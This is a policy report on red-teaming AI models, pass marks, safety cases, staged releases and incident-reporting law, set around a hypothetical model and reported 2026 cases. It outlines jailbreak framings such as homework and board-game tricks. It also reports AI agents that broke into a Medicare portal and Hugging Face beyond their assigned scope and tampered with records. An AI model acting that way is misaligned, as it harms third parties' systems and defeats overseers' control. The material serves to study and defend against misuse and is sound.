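The method works only if one team finding a flaw doesn't change the chance that the other team finds it. Teams that think alike tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. If both teams had learned from the same public guides and 14 of their flaws had overlapped instead of 10, the estimated total would fall to about 21. The teams would have found 21 different flaws, so the company would be more confident that almost none remained, even though it had found fewer.

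Or suppose Heron has 30 more flaws that appear only in languages neither team speaks. The lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 5, but 35 flaws would remain unfound. The estimate covers only flaws that at least one team had some chance of finding.

The best remedy is to choose teams with different habits. Heron's company might pair security researchers with an automated toolkit, or hire one of its teams abroad. Both teams still need the same scope, because if they covered separate topics, their lists would hardly overlap and the estimate would be far too high. Someone also has to decide when two entries describe the same flaw, preferably before knowing how the decision would affect the total.

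### Saying what was not tested

Under the Code, a developer's report to the AI Office must describe how the testers ran and scored each evaluation, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, and the limits of its safeguards. The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can request more. Random selection keeps a developer from picking only examples that make the safeguards look good.

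Anything the tests left out should be listed separately. Heron's list might read: "We tested in English and Spanish only. We did not test attacks through the service that lets customers retrain Heron. We did not test attackers who use several accounts. The longest attack lasted 40 hours. We changed the output filter after the last test." The people deciding whether to release Heron can then see which of their assumptions are untested. AISI also recommends that developers show their reasoning to outside reviewers and consider publishing a redacted version. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case built on such tests.

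### Pass marks and expert judgement

Developers and regulators could avoid much of this interpretation by agreeing on a number. China has done so in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and is aimed mainly at AI services that can shape public opinion.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
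|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 questions on 31 kinds of risk | 1,000, checked by people; another 1,000, checked by software | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The standard's main text requires the 90% mark. The sample sizes and the two refusal rates appear in an appendix of reference methods, so they carry less weight.

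Tests like these are cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them and compare the results. The last row is especially useful because without it, a provider could pass the refusal test with a model that refused everything.

But the marks measure how a service handles ordinary questions on average, not how it stands up to someone determined to misuse it. A service could refuse all 300 forbidden questions and still have a universal jailbreak that an expert would find in ten minutes. An average can also hide complete failure in one area. The standard lets a bank of 2,000 questions include as few as 20 on some risks, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 10. A model that failed all ten would lose one percentage point. The 31 risks range from subversion to discrimination and breaches of business ethics. None is specifically about hacking or weapons, although "endangering national security" could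 include them.

A provider could inflate its test scores in several ways. It builds its own question banks, so it can write easy questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model, and a provider that trained on the same questions it later used for the test could raise its score without making the model much safer. It could also keep drawing new samples until the model passes. A model that refuses 93% of forbidden questions overall should fail, but it would pass on about one in ten random samples of 300 questions, so seven samples would give it a better than even chance of passing at least once. The standard requires monthly updates to the banks, which makes memorised answers less useful. A regulator could do more by writing the questions itself, keeping them secret and counting every run. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts how far China can enforce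 the stricter parts given the fierce competition among its AI companies.

Expert judgement deals with most of these problems but creates others. An expert can follow up a half-successful attack, recognise that one answer is worse than a hundred others, and try something nobody had thought of when the test was written. But the time needed to break a model, such as "six hours", depends partly on the expert. Another expert might take two hours or give up after twenty, which makes it hard to compare models or tell whether one has improved. A company can also look for an expert who is easily satisfied.

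A pass mark works best as a minimum. FAR.AI designed its standard this way, basing it only on defences that some developers already use. If a model fails, it has a weakness that other developers have shown how to fix. Passing shows only that a model is worth experts' attention. Regulators could reasonably refuse a release because the model failed, but shouldn't approve one just because it passed.

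### How competition distorts testing

Testing can delay a launch, and bad results can delay it further. A developer with close rivals therefore has reason to prefer tests that look thorough and find little. Outsiders can't tell how often developers run such tests, but most ways of doing so leave evidence in the records.

| Distortion | What the EU Code expects | What a reviewer would notice |
|---|---|---|
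| A short window | Time to design, run and analyse the tests; at least 20 business days is appropriate for most | Fewer days than that; a safeguard changed after the last test |
| Weak access | The version with the fewest safeguards, with its reasoning and internal workings where appropriate | No results without safeguards; customers get functions that testers never had |
| Evaluators chosen by the developer | Qualified outsiders with enough time, access and staff | The developer wrote the questions or controls publication; a critical evaluator was not hired again |
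| The wrong version | A description of each version on sale and how its safeguards differ | Version codes that don't match; old attacks that work differently on the live product |

Five teams of two people, with each person working 40 hours, put in 400 hours. At $300 an hour, that costs $120,000, which is trivial for a company spending hundreds of millions on a model. The delay matters far more. Twenty business days is about a month, and in Gan's baseline a one-month delay reduces a developer's expected reward by 2.75% if it waits alone but only 0.25% if its rivals wait too. Much of the testing can run alongside other work, so the real delay is probably shorter. Even so, a minimum testing period for every developer would remove most of the reason to cut testing short.

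The testing period should be long enough to fix problems and test the fixes. If Heron's evaluators find a universal jailbreak on day 15 of a 20-day period and the company finishes its fix on day 20, the period ends before anyone has tested the fix. A reviewer should therefore check whether the last test came after the last change, as well as counting the days.

Weak access is harder to spot because evaluators may honestly report that they found nothing. If they had only an ordinary account with request limits, those limits may be why. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic wrote on its blog that giving government testers deeper access could help them find more sophisticated vulnerabilities. AISI warns that services that let customers retrain a model can create weaknesses that are hard to fix. A reviewer can list everything Heron's customers will be able to do and check that testers could do the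 same.

A developer can reasonably supply the test questions, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, because it knows exactly what its safeguards are supposed to block. AISI's finding was more damaging because the jailbreak worked on every one of OpenAI's own examples. If evaluators find nothing, however, the developer may have supplied the questions its safeguards handled best. Letting evaluators add their own questions would take very little effort. A reviewer should also ask when the developer began looking for outside evaluators. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days, but a developer could avoid outside evaluation by opening the call just before launch, on terms no serious evaluator would accept.

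The version problem can arise without bad faith, because companies keep adjusting a model until the last moment. The Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models makes the problem easier to overlook. A developer can use it if the new model scores no higher than an assessed one on quick capability tests and has no "known differences" that would materially raise the risk. The harmless retraining in Guo and colleagues' experiments could have met both conditions while destroying the refusals, because capability tests don't measure refusals and the developer wouldn't know about a change it hadn't looked for. A reviewer should treat the exemption as unsupported unless the developer has rerun its old attacks. On launch day, the reviewer can also run 50 of those attacks, chosen at random, on the product customers are using.

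## Fixing the gaps and deciding whether to proceed

An engineer who finds a flaw in a login page can rewrite the faulty lines and stop the attack for everybody. Misuse gaps can rarely be fixed so completely. Nobody can point to the part of Heron that answers a dangerous request when it comes inside a story, so the company makes the trick harder to use and measures how much harder. When Anthropic repaired a bypass of its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it reported that a new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A login page that kept out only 99% of intruders would still be broken, but that rate may be good enough for a model, depending on how often an attacker can try and what a success is worth.

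### Ways to close a misuse gap

The speeds below are rough, and developers usually combine several of these options.

| Option | Speed | Main cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model to refuse | Weeks, with testing | Computing power and staff time | May weaken other abilities; later training can undo it |
| Add or tighten a filter | Days to weeks | Extra computing on every request | Refuses some legitimate requests |
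| Check who holds each account | Days if the company already verifies identities, otherwise months | Staff time and lost sign-ups | Less privacy; honest people without papers lose access; stolen accounts still work |
| Restrict access or switch a function off | Hours | Lost revenue | Defenders lose the tool along with attackers |
| Delay the release | Immediate | Ground lost to rivals | Risks from internal use continue |
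| Cancel the release | Immediate | Most of the investment | The weights still exist and still need protection |

A developer can sometimes launch a model with a very broad filter instead of delaying it. Anthropic's tests showed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so the company launched it with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Making the filter more precise first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August, two months after the launch, Anthropic retrained the filter and cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in its own tests.

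Most of the original refusals were therefore avoidable, provided the new filter still catches as much harmful material. Anthropic checked that it "generally" does, but gave no rate. This arrangement appeals to a developer racing its competitors because the launch date doesn't move and the burden falls mostly on people with biology questions. It works only if the filter is hard to get round. Professional drug researchers were still waiting for full access in August.

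### Ranking a finding

A company with many open findings has to decide which to fix first, and the industry has no agreed scale for this. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft that scores each way of bypassing a model's hacking safeguards on four measures. Capability gain is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Breadth is the number of different attacks it helps with. Ease of weaponisation is how little work it takes to turn the bypass into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily someone could obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if no quick repair exists, but they can't lower it.

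If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to find Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

That is sensible for old vulnerabilities, but the existing tools in the comparison include other AI models. If every developer compares bypasses of its model with what rival models already provide, the weakest safeguards set the standard for the industry. A regulator could prevent this by counting only what people can get without bypassing safeguards or using models that lack them.

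### One finding, from report to closure

Suppose an outside tester tells Heron's company that the model will repair broken attack code until it works if the request is presented as marking a student's homework. The trick succeeds in 60 of 200 tries. Free tools can't repair the more complicated programs, so the capability gain is high. The trick needs only one message and works for seven of the ten kinds of attack the tester tried. The tester found it in an afternoon. The company ranks it as severe.

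That same day, the gap owner, the senior employee who answers for such findings, sends all requests of this kind to an older, weaker model. An engineering team gets the job of building a filter, and its first version blocks 199 of the team's own 200 test requests. A second team, which didn't help design the filter, presents the requests as part of a museum exhibit or a translation exercise instead of homework. It gets through in 36 of 300 tries because the designers had trained the filter to recognise homework rather than attack code.

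Their next version examines the code regardless of the story around it. The second team gets past it once in 600 fresh attempts. If the attempts are independent, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.8%, which is within the 1% limit it wrote down before the test.

The company then checks how often the filter blocks legitimate requests. Heron handles two million legitimate coding requests a day and perhaps 200 malicious ones. The filter wrongly refuses 1% of the legitimate requests, or 20,000 a day, so about 99 of every 100 requests it blocks are harmless. Engineers add a slower check that rechecks every blocked request and releases nine in ten of the harmless ones. Wrongful refusals fall to 2,000 a day, or 0.1% of legitimate requests.

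The second team has to test again, even though the latest change was meant to make Heron more helpful, because the slower check also lets a few malicious requests through. This time 4 of 1,000 attempts succeed, which puts the upper bound at 0.9%, just within the limit. The company also reruns its old attacks, including the persuasive story, in case the work has reopened an earlier gap.

Even if Heron refuses only 0.1% of requests on average, it can refuse one group of users much more often. The company finds that Heron refuses 40% of requests from people who teach computer security, and offers them verified accounts with a looser filter.

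A named person now has to accept the remaining risk. If the company suspends an account after 20 attempts, an attacker with a 0.9% chance each time has about a 17% chance of succeeding before the suspension. With ten accounts, the chance is 84%. Without this calculation, the person accepting the risk might sign a note that the flaw was 99% fixed. With it, the entry in the risk record might read: "A patient attacker with several accounts will probably get one working program. The chief operating officer accepts this risk until 1 September, when new accounts will need an identity check."

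### The decision under the European Code

After closing a finding, the developer must still decide whether Heron as a whole should go ahead. Under Commitment 4 of the EU's Code of Practice, a developer sets criteria for acceptable risk in advance, and continues to develop, sell or use a model only if the model meets them. For the four risks that every signatory must consider, the criteria are tiers based on what the model can do. One tier might be "can help an amateur break into an ordinary company's network". The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards work less well than expected.

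If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must act before going further. It can add safeguards, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, and must then assess the risk again. Commitment 5 covers the safeguards, which have to work throughout the lifecycle and withstand attempts to defeat them, including by retraining the model. The Code's examples include cleaning the training data, filtering requests, and releasing a model first to vetted users.

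Developers write their own criteria and have some reason to make them lenient, since a company with a stricter limit than its rivals will have to wait more often before proceeding. They must justify the criteria to the AI Office, and the Commission can now challenge them. But a limit can be more lenient than it looks. With 200 malicious requests a day, Heron's limit of 1% would allow about 730 successes a year. A limit on the expected number of serious attacks would show much more clearly how much risk the company was accepting.

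A developer could also place its next tier far above anything it expects to build, which would satisfy the rule about an unreached tier without constraining any release. A reviewer can test for this by checking which of the company's past or planned models would fail the criteria. If none would, the criteria don't constrain what the company releases. The reviewer should also compare each version of the criteria with the previous one to see whether a limit moved just as a model approached it.

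The criteria may not cover every model either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company assesses risk under the European and Californian rules, applies to models OpenAI has released. It covers internally used models only in some cases, and then only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. A model kept for research, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, could therefore receive a narrower assessment than a product.

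### Building a safety case

A developer that has to defend its decision needs to show how its test results support its conclusion. A safety case does this with claims, evidence and arguments linking the two. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe it as a structured, defensible argument, long used in safety-critical industries, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the method to decisions about developing a model, including training and fine-tuning, as well as deploying it.

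*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such an argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer has red-teamers attack the safeguards and measures how much effort they need. A mathematical model then converts that effort into an estimate of how far the safeguards reduce misuse, and the developer keeps updating the estimate after release. With invented numbers, a simplified version for Heron might look like this:

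| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, Heron would lead to 100 extra serious cyberattacks a year | 1,000 people would try and one in ten would succeed | Tests of Heron without safeguards; expert estimates of how many would try |
| The safeguards reduce this to 10 a year | Finding a bypass takes 40 hours, and nine in ten attackers give up first | Red-team records; expert estimates of how many would persist |
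| Published bypasses add only about 3 a year | Three become public each year and the company closes each within five days | Past repair times; unannounced rehearsals |
| The total, about 13, is acceptable | The company's limit is 20 | The limit, with its reasons and the date the company set it |

For the third row, suppose that only one in five attackers gives up while a bypass is public, because an attack then takes minutes instead of 40 hours. Attacks then occur at a rate of 80 a year. Fifteen such days produce about 3.3 attacks, and the other 350 days produce 9.6, for a total of about 13. If each repair took 30 days instead of five, the total would be about 27 and the case would fail. Heron's company learns from this calculation that its release depends on how fast it can fix bypasses after launch, which it could not have learned from any test before launch.

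The second row is the weak one because nobody has good data on how many would-be attackers give up after a day or a week of failure. If only half of them did, the total would be about 51 attacks a year. Critics of safety cases object that the whole argument can depend on an untested assumption like this, while the careful measurements around it make the document look scientific. They are right about the danger, but the company would still be making the assumption if it decided by instinct. Writing the assumption down lets a reviewer insist that the case also hold at a pessimistic value. If it doesn't, the company can restrict access until it has better evidence.

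A charge that is harder to answer is that people build safety cases to reach the conclusion they want. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that those involved had already assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the safety case largely as paperwork. An AI company a week from launch is under at least as much pressure to assume its system is safe.

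A company can have a separate team write the best case against release, record in advance which results would make it stop, and let outside reviewers choose which evidence to check. These remedies all depend on the critics having the power to delay a launch, which is the power a company racing its competitors will be least willing to give them.

In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers show their safeguards are adequate before models cross agreed capability limits. Developers would then have to make the first version of the case earlier, during training, when the product's filters may not exist yet. That version would have to focus on containment and security instead. Developers would estimate what capabilities the next stretch of training could add and show that the sandbox and the protection of the weights could handle them.

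### How Claude Fable 5 lost and regained its users

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, both models were unavailable to all users.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. On Anthropic's later scale, the capability gain would presumably be zero and the finding informational.

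This comparison shows that the particular output gave attackers little they didn't already have. It doesn't show whether the same prompts could have drawn something worse from Fable 5 on a harder target. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique hacking abilities, but press accounts summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described access to unrestricted abilities such as finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working attack code. The government did not publish its order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted, and outsiders still can't compare its evidence with Anthropic's.

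Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could access either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 in the afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The order took effect at once, and the company cut off every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

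Officials gave different reasons for the order. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' account of the letter in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Another blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. These reasons call for different remedies, since a better filter can close a bypass but does nothing to harden government systems. It was therefore unclear what Anthropic had to fix to get the order lifted.

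Export licensing was poorly suited to the problem. A licence controls who may receive something, but the flaw concerned what any user could get out of Fable 5, including American criminals, who would not have needed a licence. The order also barred some of Anthropic's employees from the models while the company was trying to repair the filter. Its legal basis was doubtful too. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and that a bill before Congress would give the department the power it was already claiming. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

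Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the controls, along with the partners' and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his letter, in which he cited "appropriate safeguards". The government knew who these users were, which could partly make up for weaker filters. Fable 5 was for the general public, so it had to wait for a technical fix. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers regained Fable 5 the next day.

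The fix was the filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic quickly followed much of a sound repair procedure. But the 99% figure covers only that technique, and Anthropic gave no rate for reworded versions or for wrongful refusals. It reported that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old ones were that strong, it is harder to see why the models had to go offline. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes had persuaded officials to lift the controls.

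In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and had not needed review by other departments. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also warned that the bureau had tools to limit models whose developers didn't follow the voluntary process in President Trump's June order. Under that process, companies can give the government access up to 30 days before release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters, however, that the company had let the government test Fable 5 before release and had received its approval. If that is right, cooperating gave Anthropic little protection.

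A narrower order could have dealt with the flaw while letting most customers keep most of Fable 5. Anthropic was already sending almost all biology questions to a weaker model, and it could probably have done the same with all hacking and vulnerability requests while it worked on the filter. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts. That process would also need to define "unsafe" because, as Reddie argues, no developer can currently build a model that nobody can jailbreak.

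### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision over GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability. It released the model in stages from 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and then more widely to paying customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. It planned to offer looser safeguards to more organisations through Daybreak, its access programme for security work.

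This kind of staged access is a reasonable defence against misuse because it keeps the most dangerous functions away from people OpenAI hasn't checked. It also gives defenders a head start. But it assumes the danger comes from what users ask for.

The attack on Hugging Face in July didn't fit this assumption, because nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to break in. Vetting can show that an organisation means no harm, but not that the model will stay within its permitted scope while it works for that organisation.

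OpenAI switched off its hacking filters for the July tests, so organisations with looser filters work in conditions somewhat closer to those tests than ordinary customers do. Reserving looser filters for the organisations OpenAI trusts most reduces misuse, but it could leave those organisations with a larger containment gap.

Those organisations need the same protections as a risky test: narrow permissions, monitoring of the model's actions, and someone ready to stop it. Before giving an organisation looser filters, OpenAI could run the model in a simulated network with those settings, count how often it attacks systems outside its scope, and publish the rate. This fault may be hard to train away, since OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

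## Reporting flaws and incidents, and correcting released models

Even after careful testing, outsiders will find flaws in a model that its developer missed, and they need a safe way to report them. The developer in turn has to tell authorities and victims when a flaw or a runaway model has caused harm. These reports need separate channels because a developer who receives a flaw report mainly needs time to fix the problem quietly, while victims of an incident need to know at once.

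### When an outsider finds a flaw

Software companies usually handle outsiders' reports through coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports the flaw privately, the company gets a fixed time to repair it, often 90 days, and the researcher then publishes. The wait protects users while the flaw is unrepaired, and the deadline pressures the company to act on the report.

This works less well for AI models. Suppose a researcher discovers that Heron will write attack code if she asks for it as the rules of a board game, and that the same trick works on three rival models. If she tells only Heron's company and publishes once Heron is fixed, she gives attackers a working method for the other three. If she tells all four companies, she has to wait for the slowest to fix its model before publishing, and any of them could leak the method in the meantime.

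Publication is also riskier when the fix is only partial. If Heron's new filter stops 99% of attempts, publishing the exact prompts will lead people to look for the 1% that still work. She could first publish the kind of flaw and the success rates before and after the fix, and withhold the prompts until other people have retested the trick and failed to make it work again.

A reported flaw can be hard to confirm. The method that triggers it may work in three tries out of ten, or stop working after an unannounced update, so an engineer who tries it once may wrongly close the report.

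In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed remedies for these problems in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They recommended a standard form for flaw reports and agreed rules of conduct for researchers, so that companies could reproduce and rank findings more easily. They asked developers to accept reports about a broad range of flaws and to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. They also called for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

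Europe has adopted part of the legal protection. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories give independent outside evaluators free access to their models after release and promise not to sue them or retaliate by technical means, which presumably include closing their accounts. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public, use their findings as a threat, or ignore the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after the company learns of the findings. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

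The promise is valuable, but it covers only evaluators the developer has accepted under its own published criteria. A customer who discovers the board-game trick by accident has no clear protection. The Code mentions anonymous reporting channels and rewards for finding flaws only as examples of what a company might do. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them but doesn't require them to reply, and its whistleblower rules protect employees rather than outside researchers. A developer could easily extend the Code's promise to anyone who follows the same conditions.

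Shared coordination has made the least progress in law. None of the reporting rules below requires a developer to warn its rivals about a flaw their models may share. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest. Under it, national response teams pass notifications to one another, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, can add fixed flaws to a public database if the manufacturer agrees. A similar body for AI could tell all four developers about the board-game trick on the same day and set one publication date.

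### Who must report an incident, and how fast

The American deadlines below come from the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is an earlier version of the bill, but the National Law Review confirms that the act Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July has the same deadlines. The Cyber Resilience Act deadlines come from the European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024).

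| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What to report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief |
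| Illinois act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The same | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief |
| All three state laws, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | As above | The same | Whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police | 24 hours from discovering the risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
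| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Serious incidents, by type | The same | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | In force since 11 September 2026 | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in connected products | A national response team and ENISA | Early warning in 24 hours and a fuller notice in 72; a final report 14 days after a fix is available, or a month after the fuller notice for an incident |

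California may shorten its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. In November, Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended cutting it to 48 hours and expanding incident reporting, according to CalMatters. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting".

In New York, the governor and legislators negotiated over both the length of the reporting deadline and what triggers it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Legislators won the shorter 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" test. Under their wording, a company might still claim that it can wait for a formal determination and count the 72 hours from there. Illinois avoids this problem by using reasonable belief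 alone.

California's 24-hour rule applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If someone has already died and the danger has passed, the company has 15 days. Summaries of these laws can mislead. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), for example, at one point describes the 24-hour rule as covering incidents that involve death or serious injury.

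### What counts as an incident

A fast deadline achieves nothing if the event falls outside the definition, and the American definition is narrow. All three states use the same one, with four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain dangerous uses or behaviours;
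- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

If a thief copied the weights of Heron's successor, which is large enough for SB 53 to cover, the law wouldn't require the company to report the theft until somebody was hurt, although the best time to warn others would be before then. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't appear to have injured anyone, so it would be reportable only if the agents' tampering with records met the fourth test, which OpenAI could dispute.

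The EU Code's definition is much broader. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of weights, whether or not they cause injury. Developers must report a breach if they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model was involved, and must include any connected near misses they have detected. A US definition this broad would improve early warning more than cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to two.

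The Cyber Resilience Act's recitals describe a vulnerability as "actively exploited" when a malicious actor has used it to cause a security breach. If another company's test agent broke into the Heron app without being told to attack, lawyers could argue over whether the agent was a malicious actor. The Act's separate category of severe incidents doesn't require a malicious actor, so Heron's company might have to report the break-in under that category. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* suggests a voluntary report when the classification is uncertain.

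### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia). According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent had been assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file.

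OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". But the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government.

OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. The delay is 83 days if both dates are in the same time zone.

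If the email had been the required report and OpenAI had discovered the break-in on 12 August, its timing would compare with each deadline as follows.

| Rule | Report due | Email of 10 September | Would the rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 14 days late | Probably not, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was small |
| California's proposal, 48 hours | 14 August | 27 days late | Only with a wider definition |
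| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days late | No; neither law had started, and both use California's definition |
| EU Code, 5 days | 17 August | 24 days late | Doubtful; an internal model, a victim outside the EU and a breach that may not be "serious" |
| Cyber Resilience Act, 24 hours | 13 August | 28 days late | No; the duty began a day after the email, and the portal wasn't OpenAI's product |

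The email came later than any of these rules' deadlines would have allowed, but probably none of the rules required OpenAI to report the break-in to anyone. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Australia now plans to make reporting of AI security breaches compulsory.

The deadline depends as much on when the clock starts as on the number of days allowed. If California's 15 days ran from the break-in itself, the report would have been due on 4 July, before OpenAI knew about it. If OpenAI had treated its August record as only a suspicion and confirmed the details on 28 August, the deadline would have moved to 12 September and the email would have been two days early. Because the clock starts at "reasonable belief", a company gains little by confirming slowly.

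A reporting deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident doesn't cover the eight weeks before OpenAI looked. Addleshaw Goddard makes the same point about the Cyber Resilience Act, which doesn't oblige manufacturers to search their older products for exploited flaws. Reporting duties therefore need to be paired with a duty to search, with a maximum time between a risky run and a review of what the model did.

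OpenAI also sent its message through the wrong channel. It emailed a public inbox for tip-offs about flaws, with "security vulnerability" as the subject. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and received hoaxes there, so its staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator didn't hear about it for nine days. Although the email described what the model had done, an agency will reasonably take longer over a tip about a weak server than over a report that an intruder has already been inside.

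Notifying a victim late also delays everyone who has to act after the victim. *What Next-Gen AI Tools Mean for European and US Cybersecurity* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues) lists European rules that give organisations 24 hours to report significant incidents and 72 hours to report personal data breaches. A European hospital can't start on either report until it knows about the break-in.

A separate duty to tell victims would fill this gap. Once a developer reasonably believed an organisation had been affected, it could have 72 hours to reach a named security contact there. If nobody acknowledged the message within a day, the developer would have to telephone, then contact the national cybersecurity agency. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to notify Services Australia by 15 August.

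### The costs of reporting early

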